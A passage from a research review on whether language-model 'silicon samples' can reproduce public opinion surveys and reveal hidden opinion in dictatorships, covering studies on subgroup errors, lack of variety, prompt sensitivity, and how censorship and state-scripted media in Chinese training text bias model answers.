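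In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a blog post for a graduate seminar, Ben Recht accepts that Pew's real and simulated samples differed but asks which was right. An online survey panel also has errors. This objection is minor for ordinary questions, because pollsters have long experience correcting those errors, but it would be serious if the question were whether citizens of a dictatorship support their leader.

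### Remembering earlier polls

A model trained on hundreds of articles about a president's approval rating can repeat the rating even if it has learned nothing about how voters think. Its estimate for the whole population will look impressive, but errors are more likely to appear in its estimates for small groups, whose answers newspapers seldom report.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the company's first study, the simulated totals on common political questions were within four percentage points of the real ones, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. The human figures for those subgroups are also unreliable. A group of 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points, so some of the apparent error may come from the survey.

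New questions are a better test of memory. The same first study had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer as personas based on 1,500 Verasight respondents. It used two frequently polled questions, on Donald Trump's approval and on voting for Congress, and a new one about housing and zoning. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes from the company's research that models perform far worse on new public opinion questions.

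Memory cannot explain every success. Kozlowski and colleagues found that GPT-3 reproduced partisan differences over masks and lockdowns even though its training text predated the pandemic. GPT-6-sol could not have read the Senate results either. Recht also mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of economics experiments published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

A model asked about hidden opinion may repeat published results instead of inferring what people think. An estimate of 95% support for Xi Jinping could come from direct polls in its training text, and an estimate of 67% could come from accounts of the list experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick. Agreement with a list experiment is good evidence of inference only if the results were published after the model's training text ended.

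### Countries instead of people

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested which part of a persona prompt makes simulated survey answers resemble real ones. Two small, freely available models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 of its respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real averages across countries.

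Given only a person's sex, age and year of birth, Qwen had a median correlation of −0.03, no better than chance. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, and the country name alone also gave 0.52. A full profile that included education, income and political views gave 0.44.

Wang then estimated each country's average from those of its neighbours, without using a language model. These estimates ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did, with a correlation of 0.55, and were much closer to the actual levels of opinion. Their median error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen.

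The models in Wang's study predicted almost none of the differences between people in the same country. In the main tests, the median correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was at most 0.028. Describing the ends of the answer scale in words raised it to 0.079 on a set of 22 questions. A simple statistical model using five demographic traits reached 0.210, so the traits did help predict answers. When Wang ran one simulation twice, 95% of the variation it produced within countries was random.

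Relying on a person's country may be sensible if it is the most useful information a model has about them. Wang replies that a model weighing its information well wouldn't become less accurate when given more. Adding details of education, work and income made Qwen's country averages less accurate, even on questions about income.

Qwen did best on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, and worse on health, income and whether people feel safe walking home after dark. Wang suggests that the model may have learned what is publicly said about each country, which is a poor guide to what residents report about their own lives. If larger models share this weakness, their answers could match how foreign journalists describe the people of a dictatorship but reveal little about what those people think. But both models in Wang's study are small and date from 2024, and all the countries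 are in or near Europe.

### Too little variety

People with the same background disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of retired teachers in a region support a new tax. A hundred of these teachers would split roughly 60 to 40, but if a model answered for each of them and always gave the most likely answer, all hundred answers would be in favour.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, also used the European Social Survey to measure this effect. They matched 14,000 simulated respondents to real ones and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes in the persona, which included personal values, accounted for 19% of the variation in the human answers. In the simulated answers, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination,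 because the attributes determine the simulated answers far more than they determine real people's answers.

One study found that simulated answers were closer than real people's answers to what is typical for someone with the given profile. Yet their correlation with the answers of the actual person behind the profile was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the models again didn't help much, because the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile left unexplained.

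Researchers had noticed the lack of variety in earlier models' answers. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the personas of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and rate their feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). ChatGPT's average ratings looked reasonable, but for many groups its individual ratings varied much less than the respondents' own.

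Bisbee and colleagues then ran regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one trait, such as education, when the others stay the same. The coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human ones in 48% of cases. In 32% of those cases, the sign flipped, so a trait associated with warmer feelings in one dataset was associated with colder feelings in the other. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed these differences.

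A simulated sample can have the right share of people giving each answer and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a group distrusts both the police and the courts, and the other half trusts both. A program that draws each answer separately will get both shares right, but about half of its simulated people will distrust one institution and trust the other, which nobody in the real group does.

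Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a score to detect this problem. They represented each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, so that people who answered alike were close together. They measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then took the distance within which 95% of real people had a simulated neighbour and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage.

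They tested six models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on American respondents to two surveys.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Language models, after correcting the share giving each answer | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
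| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, which ignore every connection between answers. The comparison slightly favors the draws, because they used the real share of people giving each answer. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match those shares, all six did better than the independent draws. So the models had learned something about which opinions go together, though less than a standard statistical model could learn from the survey itself.

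Showing a model all of a person's earlier answers, instead of at most three, also improved every score, and the full-size GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than the independent draws on the election survey. Even with these changes, the language models did not match the statistical model. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions and likewise found distorted connections between opinions.

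This weakens the argument for inferring hidden opinions. To infer opposition to the government from complaints about prices, a model must have learned which opinions occur together in the same person. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 reproduced the relationships between pairs of answers well, but they had given it each person's answers to eleven other questions. Someone who refuses to talk about politics may provide far fewer answers.

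### Exaggerated and missing group differences

Models that make the members of a group too similar can also get the differences between groups wrong. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten U.S. and Canadian surveys on subjects from health to crime. Using personas, the models predicted the answers of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. They were less accurate than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer.

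The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. This may be because people write much more about political and cultural divides than about who can get a doctor's appointment.

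This may explain why Pew found exaggerated group differences while Verasight's Senate forecasts understated them. Bisbee and colleagues also found exaggeration. ChatGPT's simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points.

Personas can even make the overall result worse. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, researchers at Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters and tried to reproduce their answers. Simulating individuals with demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers compared with asking the model for the overall figures. Prolific is an online survey platform, so, like Verasight, it has an interest in human respondents.

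Ratto found the lowest accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In the Chinese list experiments, ethnic minorities had the widest gap between stated and private support for Xi. Ratto's North American result may not carry over to China, but a researcher there would most need a model that is accurate for minorities.

### Wording and the order of answers

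Santurkar and colleagues (2023) surveyed models by labelling the answer options A, B, C and so on and reading off the probability of each, which then became a standard method. They compared these probabilities with the answers different groups of Americans gave to 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. They found, in Wang's summary, that models trained on human feedback came closest to wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans.

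In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, up to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. All of the models favoured the option labelled "A". Depending on the order of the options in a question about sex, the answers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could imply a population with far too many women or far too few.

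To remove this bias, they averaged the results over many different orderings of the options. Most of the models' answers then moved close to an even split, whatever real people had said. This suggests that a model may appear to share a particular group's views only because its answers are close to random and that group is the most evenly divided. Post-training tended to bring the answers closer to the census only among the largest models, so the problem may be smaller today.

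Answer formats can still cause errors in newer models. Qwen ranked the countries in Wang's study backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11 questions, the numerical scale ran in the opposite direction to the wording, and the prompt did not explain the numbers. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words, Qwen did no worse on such questions than on others. In these cases Qwen's answers understated what it had learned about the countries, and some of the failures that sceptics report may also come from poor prompts.

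Other studies also found that models are sensitive to small changes. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with an American election survey and reported that the models' answers were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Bisbee and colleagues repeated one of their prompts three months later, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, and got different answers. A researcher using a commercial model to track discontent over time could mistake the effect of such an update for a change in public opinion.

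### How post-training affects disagreement

Post-training may be one reason for the lack of variety. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, to test how well 45 models predict the distribution of a group's answers. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming an even split between the options. If people split 80 to 20, a prediction of either 62 to 38 or 98 to 2 would score 40.

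The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Scores rose with model size, so current models would probably do better, although more time to reason made little difference.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They used normalised entropy to measure how much people disagreed on each question, from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when people are evenly divided. On questions with broad agreement, post-training improved the score by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and was gone at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Where people were more divided than that, the post-trained models tended to do worse than the base models.

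Pretraining rewards a model for assigning some probability to everything that people write. Post-training rewards it for producing a response that raters like, which encourages it to settle on one answer. Post-training also makes models better at following instructions, and Hu and colleagues estimate that on average this benefit outweighs the harm from less varied answers. However, they read the base models' probabilities directly and had the post-trained models state percentages in words, so the two kinds of model were not tested in quite the same way.

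In Chinese surveys, direct questions put support for the Party above 90%, while list experiments put it between 50 and 70%. In SimBench, post-training generally helped models reproduce answers as lopsided as the first figure and hurt with answers as divided as the second. A post-trained model may therefore be better at reproducing what Chinese citizens say than what they think, even if no rule about sensitive subjects affects its answers. Nobody has shown this directly, and SimBench averages over many kinds of question.

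Even the best models did very badly on questions about conspiracy theories and manipulative behaviour, often worse than if they had predicted an even split between the answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models less likely to express such views. People may also be reluctant to admit them to an interviewer.

### When a correct total is enough

Supporters of silicon sampling reply that a simulated sample doesn't have to be right about everything. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three things it might need to reproduce: individual answers, the overall spread of answers, and relationships such as differences between age groups. Which matters depends on the researcher's purpose.

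One study tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a 2024 European Union survey about attitudes to AI. The models predicted individuals' answers imperfectly and often got the level of opinion wrong. But on general attitudes, several ranked age and education groups much as the survey did, and some captured differences between countries. The models did worse on attitudes to specific uses of AI at work. Conventional statistical methods trained on the real answers predicted individuals better, but their predictions, like the models', varied too little. Some loss of variety is normal when a method gives its best guess for each person.

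Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but when a model's answers vary too little, whether they do is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second support a policy, so total support is 50%. A model that gives everyone their group's most common answer will put support at 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, which also gives a total of 50%. That total is right only because the two groups lean in opposite directions. If support in the second group were 55%, the true total would be 57.5%, but the model's total would be 100%.

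Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents are suitable for trying out a questionnaire, exploring the likely direction of opinion and comparing broad sections of the population. They also describe a commercial test in which a model ranked personal-care products by people's intention to buy them. Across 57 product surveys, it achieved about 90% of the consistency people show when they answer twice. Wang allows exploratory rankings of countries, provided researchers first check each question against real data. All of these uses can tolerate errors in individual answers, unlike studying small groups or finding out which people hold an opinion and why.

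Someone studying a dictatorship may want only a total, such as the share of citizens who oppose the government, and a model's errors might cancel out in that total. On an ordinary question, a researcher can run a poll to check whether they have. Recht makes a related distinction between prediction, at which he considers language models excellent, and measurement, where he thinks the real disagreements lie. Researchers can score an election forecast when the votes come in, but in a country without free elections they rarely get a result that would show whether an estimate of private opinion was right.

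## The case that repression spoils the text before a model reads it

A language model could misjudge opinion in a dictatorship even if it had none of the faults that sceptics of silicon sampling describe, because it learns only from text that people dared to write and censors let through. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Repression makes people write less of what they think, which weakens systems trained on their text.

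Governments also publish a lot of text themselves. They script newspaper articles, and Yang (2024) describes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* how they pay for automated accounts and people who pose as ordinary users. Developers may later filter this text or train a model to decline political questions, but by then the text is already one-sided.

### Yang's test of automated censorship

Rulers who silence their critics lose information they need. Farrell (2023) explains this dilemma in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. A government wants to stop its opponents from organising, but it also wants to know how angry people are, so that a minor protest does not catch it unprepared. Some governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. The historian Yuval Harari predicted that AI would ease the dilemma, because a state could collect everything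 its citizens write and work out what they want. Yang objects that citizens who fear punishment change what they write.

To test this, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which Yang does not name. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI picked out posts to censor. Accuracy fell further during political crises. Adding more domestic posts to the training data made almost no difference, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where China's censors have no control, improved accuracy significantly. Yang reported the same main findings in a 2023 draft, but then called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) includes that draft's abstract.

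Extra domestic posts might help so little because they repeat the same few phrases. Suppose critics of a government would use 50 different phrases if they felt safe, but fear limits them to three. A classifier trained on a million posts would learn those three more thoroughly than one trained on 10,000, but neither would have seen any of the other 47 when they return in a crisis. If people abroad use 30 of the 50, their posts would help the censor more than another million from home.

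Yang attributes the larger drop during crises to people revealing their true preferences, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Crises also bring new names, places and slogans, which would confuse a classifier even in a free country if its training data were a year old. Crisis posts may not be sincere either. In the simplest version of Kuran's model, someone at *x* = 0.3, who leans towards the government, will publicly back the opposition once the reputational advantage of doing so exceeds 0.4. As the opposition grows, some of its new supporters are falsifying their preferences too.

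Apart from its training text, an automated censor's misses also depend on its threshold, the score above which it deletes a post. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that a low threshold removes many harmless posts and a high one lets real threats through. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) found a notable gap between automated and human censorship decisions in China. Poor training text could explain such a gap, but so could a badly chosen threshold.

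### Coded speech at home and plain speech abroad

The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law is more doubtful about how much censors can learn from foreign posts. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Law (2026) points out that people in China get round censorship with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. A coded post on Weibo may look nothing like a Twitter post on the same subject. Law adds that in academic simulations, imported text did not make up for the bias in domestic text.

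This is less encouraging for the censor than Farrell's account of Yang's experiment, but they could both be right, since a significantly improved classifier may still have large gaps. Law also advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors have fewer coded examples to learn from. That advice makes sense only if censors could learn something from coded posts on those platforms.

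Codes matter differently to someone trying to read opinion, because they keep a trace of it in the text. The New Republic's *Lessons from China’s Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression*, on Yi-Ling Liu's book *The Wall Dancers*, describes a drunk driver who killed a student in 2010 and shouted "My father is Li Gang!" as he tried to flee. Li Gang was a local security official, and the phrase went viral. The words don't criticise anyone, so a program that searched for political vocabulary would miss their political meaning. A language model that had read a newspaper's explanation might recognise it, but the codes that survive longest are probably those that nobody has explained in print.

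Some opinions leave little or no usable text. In September 2025, live microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them, so a program that collected pages a week later would have found few of them. Protesters against COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which left no text to collect.

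### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang had earlier worked with the political scientist Margaret Roberts on whether censored text changes what a program learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by a Chinese company, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked entirely since May 2015. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers. Its editors must register their real names, and reviewers check every edit before it appears. Pages on national leaders and other political subjects may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square killings, the site returned an error.

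The study used word embeddings that other researchers had trained on Baidu Baike and Wikipedia with the same method. It scored each political word by subtracting its average closeness to a set of negative words from its average closeness to a set of positive words. It then divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' results by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

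| Subject | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General praise against general criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the results follow the Party's line, but some depend on which words the researchers used for comparison. Freedom was much closer to chaos in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but the two hardly differed on freedom when the researchers compared it with words of general praise and criticism.

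The last row is the most useful for understanding censorship. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to treat dissidents harshly, but it did not do so in general praise and criticism. They suspect that the text left after censors removed material about these people was too sparse for the program to learn any firm association. Of 18 denounced figures, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

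Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings to build programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. They trained all the programs on the same labelled headlines and tested them on about 12,600 others containing political words. With the most accurate type of program, the Baidu Baike version was right 82.8% of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6%. These overall figures don't show how the errors differed. The programs built on Baidu Baike were more likely to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action as negative. One of them gave a negative label to "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does", which human readers considered positive.

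Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Wikipedia also imperfectly reflects what Chinese people would write if they were free to, because it lost readers and contributors in mainland China as a result of the block. Its remaining contributors may think differently about democracy for reasons of their own.

### State-scripted news in training data

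Yang and Roberts's study of encyclopedias showed the effects of censorship on an older kind of program. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with five other researchers, looks for the effects of state publishing on large language models in six studies, five of them about China. The researchers collected 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed on instructions from the central government, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. They call this state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects.

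In Study 1, the researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They compared five-word sequences and counted a page as a match if enough of them overlapped. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying. About 3.1 million of the 190 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, so the state's wording was concentrated in the subjects that a researcher would ask about.

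The matches outnumbered pages from the Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio counts the matches by copied wording but the Wikipedia pages by web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, because other websites had copied the text.

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so Study 2 looked for signs that the models had been trained on such text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it could supply the rest almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

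Study 3 tested whether training on the text changes a model's answers. The team took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave every version the same post-training in English. GPT-4o then judged whether each version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. For the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles, it judged them more favourable almost 80% of the time.

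All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but described China's system as a hybrid.

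The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, however slightly. It does not estimate how many people support the government. The experiment also gave the state's scripted articles an advantage by training the model on them last, because models tend to be more influenced by later training text. In ordinary pretraining, the articles would be mixed with everything else.

### The same question in two languages

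Study 4 compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, on the assumption that a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. The researchers translated the answers so that the judges could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers and chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

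The team repeated the comparison on other models, with a language model as the judge. The gap was larger in the bigger models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Study 5 found the same difference with questions about Xi or the Party that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

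Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, once in the national language and once in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. The pattern generally held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

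A gap between languages does not by itself prove that a model has absorbed propaganda. If people who write in Chinese think better of Xi than people who write in English, a model that tracked opinion perfectly would also answer more favourably in Chinese. Even the Chinese list experiments found majority support for Xi, which is probably more than he has among people writing in English. Waight and colleagues recognise this problem and address it mainly in Study 3. Scripted news changed the model's answers more than other state-controlled news on the same events, which suggests that the state's wording has an effect beyond writing about China in Chinese. But that comparison comes from a small model in artificial conditions, and the results for 37 countries are only correlations.

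### Newer models and remaining doubts

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had retired most of the models it studied by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated their analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held. The updated comparison covers 38 countries. The newer models also completed the state's phrases far more often than the older ones, as one would expect of larger models that memorise more.

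According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, the new results leave out questions that a model refuses to answer, whereas the paper included the refusals. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions in the comparison of countries, so leaving them out makes little difference. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%. If it refused the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers are weak evidence of how it would portray a government on the subjects where people are most likely to hide their views.

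Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their collection misses most of the state's indirect influence, such as articles that editors soften without instructions, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher than 1.64%. They also can't measure the effect directly, because they have no copy of a commercial model trained without state media. They consider none of the six studies decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six. That seems a reasonable conclusion about how models portray governments, though it leaves open how far those portrayals differ from what citizens privately think.

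State text may also reach a model after training. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, examines the sources that chatbots cite when they search the web. Chatbots often send users to state media because it is free to read, while many large Western outlets charge readers or block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. If a researcher lets a model search the web before it estimates public opinion, the estimate could reflect the official view, whatever was in the training data.

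### Missing text and added text

Censorship and state publishing can bias an estimate in the same direction but need different corrections. Suppose that 60 people in a town support the government, 40 oppose it, and each would write one post if they felt safe. If a model has learned the balance of posts, its estimate of support will be the share of posts in favour.

| What happens to the posts | In favour | Against | Apparent support |
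|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes freely | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Fear or censorship removes 30 opposing posts | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| The state adds 100 favourable posts | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Both | 160 | 10 | 94% |

If the state's 100 posts were the only problem, a researcher who could recognise them could discard them and recover the right answer. This is difficult in practice because most of the matching pages in CulturaX came from sites with no obvious link to the government. If the 30 missing posts were the only problem, the researcher could correct the estimate only by knowing how many opponents had kept quiet, which is what they are trying to find out. Collecting ten times as much text from the same town would give 600 posts in favour and 100 opposed, and the estimate would still be 86%.

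Missing text can also leave a model with no information about a subject, as with the dissidents in Baidu Baike. Added text is more likely to produce a fluent, confident answer. Someone using a model to gauge public opinion might notice that its answers about a banned activist lack detail, but has less reason to doubt a well-written paragraph about how much people trust the Party.

Both problems occur in China. Interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes online text in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, as "already pre-censored" and says it also contains propaganda. Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so developers have little other Chinese text to draw on. The problem should be smaller for a dictatorship whose citizens share a language with freer countries. A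 model can learn about Cuba from Spanish text written in Madrid or Buenos Aires, though more of what it learns then comes from people who do not live in Cuba.

Censorship removes some opinions more than others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, summarise earlier research on China which found that even very harsh criticism of the government can stay online, while censors concentrate on posts that could help people act together. Rulers have a reason to allow complaints, which help them identify corrupt officials and failed policies. Chinese text may therefore reveal much more about what annoys people than about whether they would protest. A model trained on it might estimate dissatisfaction with local services fairly well but badly underestimate support for a demonstration.

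Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in dictatorships influence AI developed in democracies, and that text from democracies helps authoritarian governments build better tools for repression. Yang's Twitter result is an example of the second effect.

### What a censor's failure leaves open

Yang measured how well AI predicts which posts are politically sensitive, which depends on the censor's rules. Those rules may permit a furious complaint about a hospital but not an invitation to a patriotic march. A program could therefore be poor at applying them and still learn something about how people feel. The experiment does not show that private opinion has vanished from Chinese text or that no model could recover it.

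A censor also has to judge each post separately, whereas an estimate of public opinion needs only a total. Suppose that a harmless phrase appears in 12% of posts by opponents of a government and 10% of posts by its supporters. The phrase is almost useless for deciding who wrote a particular post. But if it appears in 10.8% of a million posts, then opponents wrote 40% of them, because

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 10% = 10.8%.

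Faint traces can therefore add up. But as with complaints about prices, links learned from people who speak freely may not hold for those who keep quiet. If the true figures at home are 11% for opponents and 10% for everyone else, the same 10.8% would mean that opponents wrote 80% of the posts.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that large language models could learn to pick out political dissent from only a few examples, because they have already learned so much about language. They are also trained on much more varied text than the classifier in Yang's experiment, including foreign news and writing by emigrants. Similar material helped the classifier when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about models trained on domestic text than about those trained on text from across the web.

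The language comparisons support the same conclusion. A model that praises Xi in Chinese and is less favorable in English has learned more than one account of Chinese politics, and state media has not erased the others. But the English answer is not necessarily closer to what Chinese citizens think, since it may reflect the views of foreign journalists, just as the Chinese answer may reflect those of the Publicity Department. Averaging the two would not help unless the researcher knew how wrong each was. Neither Yang's experiment nor the six studies by Waight and colleagues compared a model's answers with a list experiment or any other measure of private opinion.

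## Do models track private opinion on sensitive questions?

Researchers have often tested language models on subjects where people may not answer honestly, such as race and refugees. Nearly all of these tests compare a model's answers with people's answers to direct survey questions. They can show whether a model gives more socially approved answers than people give openly, but they reveal little about how closely its answers match private opinion.

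On average, the post-trained models in these tests gave more socially approved answers than real respondents did. If the respondents had already shifted their answers in the same direction, the models were further from private opinion than an ordinary poll.

### Approved answers on American surveys

In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) adapted silicon sampling so that each persona no longer had to be based on a real respondent. They calculated the shares of respondents with different traits, such as race, age and party, among 5,441 people in the 2020 American National Election Studies, then drew eight traits for each persona at random from those shares. GPT-3.5 answered as the personas. This worked well for the presidential vote. Over ten runs, an average of 57.4% of personas chose Joe Biden, compared with 58.9% of respondents.

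The simulation worked much less well on ten other questions. Income inequality was the only topic on which a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated answers from the real ones. Asked whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better or worse place to live, 90% of personas chose "better".

| | Survey respondents | GPT-3.5 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity makes the country better: white | 54% | 87% |
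| Diversity makes the country better: Black | 55% | 98% |
| In favour of same-sex marriage: white | 70% | 77% |
| In favour of same-sex marriage: Black | 57% | 96% |

Black and white respondents held nearly the same views on diversity, but the model made Black personas almost unanimous. It also got wrong which group was more supportive of same-sex marriage. Sun and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's post-training is responsible. OpenAI trained the model to avoid harmful statements about race, gender and similar subjects, and the model may have kept avoiding them even when answering as a persona.

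Another possible explanation is that the models exaggerate the majority view within a group, a tendency that *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also reports. In all four rows of the table, the approved answer was also the majority answer, so a model that only exaggerated majorities would have erred in the same direction. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a question on which most people openly give the less approved answer. This would be even harder in a dictatorship, where support for the leader is usually both the approved answer and the majority answer.

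The model's error is large compared with any bias from polite answers in the survey. Suppose that 55% of Black respondents say diversity improves the country but only 50% believe it. The survey would then overstate private opinion by 5 points, and the model would overstate it by 48.

### Models that recognise a questionnaire

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a similar tendency without comparing models with a population. They gave several models a 100-item personality questionnaire that measures five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and stress). They varied the number of items in each prompt from one to 20.

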